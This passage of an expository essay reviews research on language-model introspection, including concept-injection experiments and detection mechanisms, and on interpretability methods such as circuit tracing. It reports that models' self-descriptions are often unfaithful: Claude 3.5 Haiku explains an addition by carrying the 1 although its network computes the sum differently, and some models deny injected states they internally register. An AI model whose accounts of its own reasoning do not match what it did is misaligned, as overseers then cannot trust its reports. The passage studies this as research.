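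When Lindsey injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, the model did not answer yes more often, which is evidence that the vectors don't just make "yes" more likely. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections when the prompt let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. He tried this prompt in case the model was claiming detections only because it had no other way to mention the concept.

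In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the vector for "bread" while the model read the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word, and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activity before the word appeared, and not only on recognising the word in its reply.

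### The training stage at which detection appears

Lindsey also tested some base models. They raised many false alarms, and none did better on injected trials than on control trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, examines why in the most detail, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The base version claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 per cent of control trials and about 40 per cent of injected ones, so its answers gave no information about whether a thought had been injected.

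The researchers tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of training to find out when this changes. The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning both raised many false alarms and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. The model could distinguish them after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected.

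Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use different losses. Write $y^+$ for the preferred response to a prompt $x$ and $y^-$ for the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training:

$$-\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

DPO instead lowers

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

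where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $\beta$ is a constant and $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a fixed copy of the model. This loss depends on how much the model's preference for $y^+$ over $y^-$ has grown, so the rejected response matters as much as the preferred one.

The official training stages also differ in their data, so Macar and colleagues ran their own comparison. Most runs started from the fine-tuned model and used 5,000 preference pairs. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is zero for a model that answers at random.

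| Training | Detections minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 |
| Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with the pairs shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the pairs reversed | −21.8 |

Training that contrasted preferred responses with rejected ones helped, but training on the preferred responses alone did not. The subject of the responses mattered much less, since every category of preference data produced some of the ability by itself. Removing the reference copy from the loss made little difference.

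However, the effect is small. Even the model with 14.4 points named the right concept in only 7 per cent of injected trials. The negative scores may also be partly an artefact. The language model that graded the answers was instructed to count garbled ones as "no". Injections can garble answers, so they could reduce the number of "yes" answers for reasons unrelated to detection. This is a particular concern for base models, which have not been trained to answer questions.

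### How the network detects an injection

Macar and colleagues traced the detection in the post-trained version of Gemma to two groups of features, which are components of the network's activity that an interpretability tool separates out. One group, which they call gates, supports the answer "no" and is most active when there is no injection. The other group, called evidence carriers, is found just after the layer where the vector enters and becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, and the model can then answer "yes".

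There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and each contributes little. Some respond to particular subjects, such as a feature for geological terms that activates when "granite" is injected. Others respond to surprised interjections in informal writing. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on a common set of gates.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they reset 200 gates during injected trials to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying the gates' values from injected trials into a run without an injection made the model report a detection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Switching off the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. This gate responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that post-training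 built part of the mechanism rather than only making the model more likely to use it.

Naming the concept depends mostly on other, later parts of the network. This makes sense, because a bread vector in a late layer can make the word "bread" probable without the network detecting that anything is wrong.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between components in three smaller post-trained models. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions, or nowhere, and scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own output to work out the answer. A group of 32 attention heads (the units that copy information between tokens) affected whether the model reported any position. One or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. When the researchers redirected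 these heads to a different position, the model usually named that one instead. Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head with a large effect, perhaps because their task did not require the model to find a location.

Post-training also seems to suppress the ability. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activity that produces refusals, detections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They then used true reports about 400 concepts to train a single bias vector, a fixed set of numbers added to one layer's activity in every run. On 100 other concepts, it raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points without causing any false alarms. The share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points. The vector also helped when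 they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector, and the layers where injection worked best stayed much the same. They conclude that the vector mainly strengthens a mechanism the post-trained model already has.

### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model may carry information about an injected concept and still deny the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a post-trained model, only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They removed the injected vector before asking about it, so any remaining trace was in the model's stored vectors for the earlier tokens. The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, so almost all sampled answers would still have been denials.

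The researchers then applied the network's final output step to its middle and late layers, to see which answer was most likely at each layer. The signal appeared around layer 48 of 64. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent in layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last few layers.

Changing the prompt brought some of this signal into the answer. When the question followed a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without. But the highest accuracy, 84 per cent, came from a vague question after meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. The explanation therefore can't account for all the improvement.

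*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a starker gap between models' internal information and their answers. Ferrara altered the activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Given one altered and one unaltered trial, their answers identified the altered one 50.07 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Yet a simple classifier using the same internal activity detected whether it had been altered with 75 per cent accuracy in one model and 95.8 per cent in another. One model always gave the same answer but expressed less confidence after an alteration.

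The gap also appears with a more specific state. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a pain-related pattern of activity that changes a model's behaviour and can still be read where the model forms its answer. Prompting raised reports of the pattern by at most 2.2 percentage points over matched controls, although the model could learn to name it without error.

### Base models can locate a disturbance

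If post-trained models can carry information they don't report, base models might too. The yes-or-no question could be a poor test of this, since the model has to judge whether its activity is abnormal with nothing to compare it to.

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, gave models two sentences, disturbed the models' activations for one of them by adding random noise or setting some values to zero, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B did better than chance, and every later version was more than 95 per cent accurate. The post-trained models also correctly answered simple questions about the sentences' content, so the disturbance did not simply make them choose the altered sentence whatever the question. For this kind of disturbance, preference optimisation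 made OLMo more reluctant to say "yes" when uncertain, but no worse at detecting the disturbance.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the base version of OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences and altered its internal activity for one of them. When they made a strong change in the first layer, the model identified the right sentence 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. When they made a change of the same strength six layers later, it did so only 37.7 per cent of the time, so failing at one layer doesn't show that a model is generally unable to detect such changes.

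The model became able to report the location well after the information was available in its internal activity. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a tiny part of the total, its answers were still no better than guesses, but a simple classifier could find the altered sentence from the model's activity 98.3 per cent of the time. Even before training, with random parameters, the classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time, because an injection leaves a trace that later layers carry forward automatically. Next-token training evidently taught the network to use this trace in its answers, but reading such an obvious trace may require much less than general access to its own computation.

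### Does the model know what was injected?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 per cent of injections, with no false alarms in 30 control trials. It named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" more often than any other wrong word.

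The wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words with no clear relation to the injected concept. If the mechanism were sensitive to content, we would expect related errors, such as "mountain" for "volcano". Wrong guesses also came sooner, about 12 words into the answer, while correct guesses could take about 43. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model detected about as many injections, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when they had injected it in the later layers. Continued injection seems to push the right word into the answer after the model has claimed a detection.

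Their controls also showed that some of Qwen's claims to detect injected thoughts were spurious. With injections at many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received a thought as often as it claimed this of itself. At one of the better settings, it agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as if it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At this setting, it still claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made these false claims.

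Singh and colleagues question whether models really detect injected concepts. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activity and no manipulation, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Their answers may therefore depend on whether the situation is unusual, whatever the cause. Accuracy alone would also not show that a model monitors its own thoughts, since a short program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold could be accurate too.

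There are good replies to parts of this objection. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly in one's own activity is a form of introspection if the report depends on that activity and doesn't merely turn it into words. In their experiment, the model rarely reported a position where the concept's name had been put into the text without an injection, so an odd word was not enough to trigger a report. Macar and colleagues found pairs of opposite vectors that both triggered detection, which a rule based on a single direction could not explain. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues could often tell from Qwen's late layers which of nine concepts they had injected, even though they had removed the vector before questioning the model. They identified "programming" correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald answer that traces of a concept can persist without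 being available to the mechanism that detects the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald still call the detection introspection. They compare it to an influential 1977 psychological theory that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. If introspection is an accurate report caused by the state it describes, "something unusual is happening" can qualify, but "I am thinking about apples" usually doesn't, and the confusion with manipulated prompts casts doubt on whether "someone has altered my activity" does.

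### Do models know what they know?

Knowing whether one can answer a question is a less artificial kind of self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues, whom Lindsey cites, found in 2022 that the probabilities larger models assigned to multiple-choice answers were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time. Models could also learn to predict whether they knew an answer.

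The next-token loss directly rewards calibration. Suppose that, on questions of some kind, the answer the model favours is the one in the text a fraction $p$ of the time, and the model gives it probability $q$. With two options, the average loss is

$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. If $p = 0.7$, a model that gives its favoured answer 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, and an overconfident one that gives it 0.95 has a loss of 0.93. Pre-training therefore encourages a network to track how reliable its predictions are, at least where the texts it reads contain correct answers. But these probabilities are not reports, and a model can be well calibrated without being able to describe its uncertainty accurately.

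Even an accurate report may come from knowledge about the kind of question being asked. Lindsey and colleagues examined how one model distinguishes people it knows about from those it doesn't, and found that the mechanism for judging familiarity seemed to be separate from the one that retrieves facts. The model was predicting its own success without inspecting the retrieval.

Comparing a model with an outside observer helps separate these cases. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same record of that behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and that a model is most similar to itself. A model might also predict its behaviour by simulating what it would do, which requires access to its own abilities but no representation of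 its current state.

Some self-knowledge arises as a by-product of other training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. The model came to describe those preferences fairly accurately without being trained to do so. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned through ordinary supervised fine-tuning to start its answers with arbitrary words. It could then predict the first word of its answer to a question, although its training had not included such predictions. It may only have learned to associate each question with a word, and used that association both to answer the question and to make the prediction. In both cases, the model reported something it had learned, which is easier to explain than a report on what is happening inside it at that moment.

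### What this implies about next-token training

The experiments with OLMo provide the best evidence for a narrow version of the sceptic's claim. Macar and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same preferred responses with two different losses, and found that the contrastive loss produced yes-or-no detection while the next-token loss did not. This comparison isolates the training method, whereas failures in base models alone could have had many causes. Macar and colleagues did not find out why the contrastive loss has this effect.

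A next-token loss can teach a model to report its internal states. During ordinary pre-training, nobody injects vectors into the network, so learning to detect an injection would not improve any prediction. Researchers can change this by writing training texts that depend on whether there was an injection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses the ordinary next-token loss to train small models to locate injections, and Rubin and colleagues cite it as showing that such training improves their accuracy. In a study that Macar and colleagues cite, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections of unfamiliar concepts, with no false alarms. Ferrara found no ability to detect such alterations in eight ordinary models, but a model fine-tuned to report them classified all 200 trials correctly.

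Yes-or-no detection is therefore difficult at least partly because of the training data. The nine-sentence test shows that ordinary pre-training is already enough for locating a disturbance.

Detecting an injected vector is also a very different task from reasoning. A model can correct the student's proof by comparing written lines of algebra, without detecting anything about its own activity. Base versions of OLMo 2, for example, could recover from errors that researchers had planted in a chain of thought, but the base version of OLMo 3.1 could not report whether a thought had been injected.

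## What can and cannot be explained about a trained network?

Models describe their own workings unreliably, so researchers who want to know how a network reaches an answer have to look inside it. Its developers wrote the code for the architecture, chose the training objective, and can print out every weight and every activation (the numbers a network computes on the way to an output). But they mostly don't know which algorithm the weights and activations implement.

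Suppose a model answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Its developers could list every multiplication that led to the answer, but the list would have billions of entries, and they couldn't tell from it whether the network carried a 1, recalled the sum or did something else. Millière and Buckner point out that one could write a language model as a single mathematical function and still be unable to explain what it does in a particular case.

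### Levels of explanation and kinds of opacity

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that fully understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a pocket calculator, these might be addition, binary arithmetic with carrying, and transistors.

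Keller and Eisenmann apply Marr's levels to language models. People understand the hardware very well, since it consists of logic gates that follow simple rules. They also seem to know which problem the model solves, because they chose the objective. The gap in understanding is at the algorithmic level. The transformer's code specifies an algorithm of a sort, a fixed series of matrix multiplications, but the same code runs the network before and after it learns to add. Training changes only the weights, and the code doesn't describe what they do.

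The computational level, which describes what problem the network solves, is also less certain than it looks. Developers specified next-token prediction, but predicting what follows "36+59=" amounts to solving an addition problem, which nobody specified.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) reviews several ways philosophers have divided up opacity. Florian Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. For example, someone studying a network trained to identify leap years might discover that it checks whether the year is divisible by four, but have no idea why training led to this rule. Someone else might study the whole course of the training and never notice the rule. Anders Søgaard draws a related distinction between why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and why its parameters have the values they do.

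Secrecy also makes a network opaque, but only to outsiders. They have to rely on reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, while OpenAI's engineers can read the code.

### What developers admit

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes both. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers said they lacked "human-understandable explanations" for particular outputs, but this comes from an answer by ChatGPT, which a person at OpenAI then confirmed.

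These are admissions about the algorithmic level. Neither Altman nor Amodei denied that their engineers know the architecture and can inspect the weights, or claimed that explanation is impossible. In his essay, Amodei called for more research on the problem. "We do not understand" is also too sweeping if it means that nobody understands any part of these networks, because Amodei's company had published detailed explanations of some of Claude's answers a few weeks earlier.

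### How circuit tracing works

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind those explanations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. This is probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them. The researchers therefore obtain features by training a separate set of components to imitate part of the network in a more readable form.

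The part they imitate is the operation in each layer that transforms every token's vector separately. Let $x^\ell$ be the vector that enters this operation in layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ the vector that comes out. The features have activities $a^\ell$, and together they produce an imitation $\hat y^\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

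JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training brings $\hat y^\ell$ close to $y^\ell$ and penalises active features, so only around a hundred are active at each token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the researchers used up to 30 million features in total. They labelled each feature by looking at texts in which it was active.

For a given prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original, and they hold fixed which tokens attend to which. The direct influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's activity times a connection weight, and these influences add up. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with activity 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.0 to the feature "say Austin", and a "capital" feature with activity 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2, for a total of 2.2. The researchers draw all these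 influences as a graph, then prune it to about a tenth of its nodes. The pruned graph typically still explains about 80 per cent of the behaviour that the full graph explains.

The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original network. To test it, researchers change the corresponding activity in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They need this step because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right equipment, one might read the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

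### Dallas, a rabbit and a sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out that the state is Texas.

In the graph, the Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Interventions on the original model supported this. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate step that it never wrote down. But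 the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, so the model had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme, even though it outputs one token at a time. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the original couplet, steering the model towards another word worked only at the line break.

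The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the features may have missed some of its plans. The model had also been through post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage of training taught it to choose a word in advance. Still, the path-star networks had failed to learn this general kind of problem, in which the right first choice depends on a later token.

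To add 36 and 59, the network runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of final digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is how a person would explain it but not how the network calculated it.

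The model also uses its table of final digits when the text contains no written sum. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model predicts the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is evidence that the model uses addition to predict the year, rather than only recalling a memorised citation.

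### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight into the network for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the network does. The researchers also published selected successes, which show that the mechanisms they describe exist but not how common they are.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the imitation without any corrections. In a small 18-layer model, they replaced the original operations with features, and the most likely next token stayed the same 50 per cent of the time. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure.

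The most serious gap was attention. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", a network can continue it by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word that came next. The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the network attended to it. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War likewise left out how the model identified 1945 as the right option.

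The corrections are another problem because they are themselves unexplained. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with jumbled capitals and letters, nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were corrections, and the researchers couldn't trace what made the model refuse. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although an answer may depend on a feature staying off. Many features are also too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them.

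Finally, the imitation may produce the right activity by a different mechanism from the network's. The graphs predicted an intervention's effects reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later. Even for addition, where the researchers could check every pair of two-digit numbers, they at first mislabelled several features.

### Progress since then

In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and added this missing explanation to their graphs, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of their posts.

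A newer method translates activity into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector $h$ in words and another copy to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. If $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average vector, their measure of success is

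$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}.$$

Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Haiku. At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the network's activity. In one case, the model then wrote of "a ferocious mouse", but this steering worked only about half the time. The descriptions also contain false details. For example, the description of a passage about a dynasty may name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

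*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words the activity in a layer makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, the lens uses the average effect of a small change in it on the final layer,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t,$$

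over a thousand prompts. Averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from the activity's effect in one particular text. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the activity that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

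Both tools are better at showing what a network represents than how it computes, so they complement circuit tracing rather than replace it.

### Yampolskiy's dilemma

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that for certain decisions by advanced AI systems, no explanation can ever be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He reasoned that an explanation that leaves something out isn't fully accurate, while one that includes everything may be too complicated for a person to understand.

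The argument assumes that these decisions have no shorter explanation that is just as accurate. But a decision may take a lot of computation and still have such an explanation. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes about a million small multiplications, more than anyone could keep in mind, but people understand the method completely because every step follows the same few rules. A decision is beyond explanation in Yampolskiy's sense only if its steps have no such common pattern. His conclusion also leaves open how many decisions are like this, and how accurate a comprehensible explanation of them could be.

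### A theorem about short explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a precise version of the first half of the dilemma. He treats a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function $g$ that approximates it. The complexity $K(g)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $g$. The smallest error that any explanation of at most $k$ bits can have is

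$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \min_{K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f, g),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the two functions disagree. Rao proves that if $k < K(f)$, this error is greater than zero. If an explanation that short never disagreed with the model, its program would also compute $f$, and would be shorter than the shortest program that does.

The theorem gives no minimum size for the error, which can be very small. Suppose the leap-year network has learned the modern calendar perfectly. The calendar repeats every 400 years, so we can count exactly how often a simpler explanation of the network's answers is wrong.

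| Explanation | Years wrong in every 400 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| It always says no | 97 | 24.25% |
| It says yes if the year is divisible by 4 | 3 | 0.75% |
| The same, but no if the year is divisible by 100 | 1 | 0.25% |
| The same, but yes if the year is divisible by 400 | 0 | 0% |

Divisibility by 4 is easy to remember, predicts 99.25 per cent of the answers and fails only in years that one can identify in advance, such as 1900. It is always correct from 1901 to 2099. The longer explanation in the third row is worse over that period because it is wrong for 2000. Rao likewise finds that explanations can be much simpler when they cover only a limited range of inputs.

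The theorem holds for the worst error over all inputs, but it can fail for the average error if some inputs never occur. If people ask the network about leap years only from 1901 to 2099, divisibility by 4 has an average error of zero, although the network's full rule is more complex.

A large network can have a low $K(f)$. For example, a network with a billion weights that only adds has a short and perfect explanation. No general method can calculate $K(f)$, so it is hard to say how much the theorem rules out for any real model. The length of a program is also a poor guide to whether people can understand it. A short program can be very hard to follow, and a telephone directory is easy to understand even though reproducing it takes a long program.

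Most functions have no short description. There are $2^{1024}$ ways to answer yes or no to 1,024 different inputs, but fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in eight million has a program that short. Training, however, favours patterns that recur in the data rather than choosing functions at random, and these patterns make short explanations possible.

Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, negligible error and explanations that people can interpret. How much this matters in practice depends on what counts as negligible, and for many purposes an error of 0.75 per cent would count.

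Rao's definition of an explanation refers only to inputs and outputs. By this standard, carrying the 1 would be a perfect explanation of Haiku's correct sums, even though the network does something else.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation can fit a network even when its internal steps are checked as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks so small that they could try every candidate explanation of a given kind. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs $x$ and $y$ is 1.

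There are several ways to compute XOR, including these two:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & p = x \vee y, \quad q = x \wedge y, \quad \text{output } p \wedge \neg q \\
\text{B:}\quad & p = x \wedge \neg y, \quad q = \neg x \wedge y, \quad \text{output } p \vee q
\end{aligned}
$$

A and B always produce the same output, but their intermediate steps can differ. If both inputs are 1, $p$ and $q$ are both 1 in A and both 0 in B.

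Researchers can test whether a network implements an algorithm by copying intermediate values from one run into another. For inputs 1 and 0, algorithm A has $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so its output is 1. If we replace $q$ with its value for inputs 1 and 1, which is 1, the output becomes 0. If certain neurons in the network represent $q$, copying their activity from a run on inputs 1 and 1 into a run on inputs 1 and 0 should also change the network's output from 1 to 0.

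Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms for XOR, and both passed all such tests perfectly, each in several different places in the network. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and found many, each with several valid interpretations. This is possible partly because the researcher decides which neurons stand for $q$ and which levels of activity count as 0 or 1. With only four possible inputs, there are few chances to detect a wrong choice.

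Large language models may not have as many equally good explanations. A wrong explanation has more chances to fail when a behaviour has millions of possible inputs, although a larger network also has more places where one might happen to fit. Different explanations can also be compatible. For example, Haiku's two-step route from Dallas to Austin and its shortcut can both be real, because the network can use both at once. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but differ in the algorithm or its location.

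They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough for that purpose, but finding out which algorithm the network uses requires stricter tests or several independent kinds of evidence. For Haiku's addition, the interventions show that the estimate and the table of final digits affect the answer, but they don't rule out another description that fits equally well.

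### What outputs alone can show

Even more explanations remain possible without access to the inside of a network. Haiku could have reached its answer of 95 by carrying the 1, by combining an estimate with a final digit, or by recalling a memorised sum. Millière and Buckner argue that a system's outputs are not enough evidence of its mechanism. A test of a human ability relies on assumptions about how people solve it, and a language model may pass it in another way.

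A network's outputs can rule out some mechanisms. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, which a network could easily store. A table for pairs of twenty-digit numbers would need about $10^{40}$ entries, far more than the number of parameters in any network. A network that reliably adds random numbers of that length must therefore use some procedure to compute the sums.

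Mistakes can narrow the possibilities further. A network that failed to carry would output 85 for 36 + 59. One that got the final digit right but estimated the total poorly might output 85 or 105. Many answers of 105 would therefore be evidence against a failure to carry. But mistakes can only help distinguish between mechanisms that someone has already thought of, and before anyone looked inside Haiku, few people would have proposed the one that Lindsey and colleagues found.

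Outputs are better evidence of whether a system is reliable than of how it works. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method for imaging black holes as long as other methods provide independent checks. People similarly trusted microscopes before fully understanding how they worked. Trusting a method for this reason doesn't require or provide an explanation of how it works.

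### One answer or the whole network

Yampolskiy's and Rao's limits apply to explanations that must be completely accurate, and in Rao's case accurate for every input. Most researchers ask much narrower questions. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of the model's activity, which suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They found a likely cause of the behaviour without explaining the rest of the network.

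How much of a network researchers must understand depends on the question. One well-tested poem is enough to show that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, but researchers would need a method that works on every poem to show that it always does. Their method found planned words in about half of the poems.

Claims that a network never does something are even harder to establish. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism with their method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that such a mechanism exists, and the method would detect it 25 per cent of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 43 per cent.

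## What does opacity show about whether networks reason?

In January 2023, the computer scientist Matt Welsh wrote that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Robin Hill, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, quotes him and replies that people know exactly how deep learning works. Each is right about something, since developers know the arithmetic but mostly not the algorithm. From this gap in their knowledge, people draw, or come close to drawing, four conclusions:

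1. Neural networks do not really reason.
2. They may well reason, or even be aware.
3. Nobody is entitled to deny that they reason.
4. Their behaviour can tell us nothing about whether they reason.

### Opacity with and without reasoning

The opacity of neural networks does not show that they cannot reason. That conclusion would follow only if a system had to be explainable to reason, and people reasoned long before anyone knew what a neuron was. Few people make this argument explicitly. More often, they simply deny that networks reason. Mind Matters' *No, Large Reasoning Models Do Not Reason* (2025), for example, calls language models "just text predictors" without arguing from opacity.

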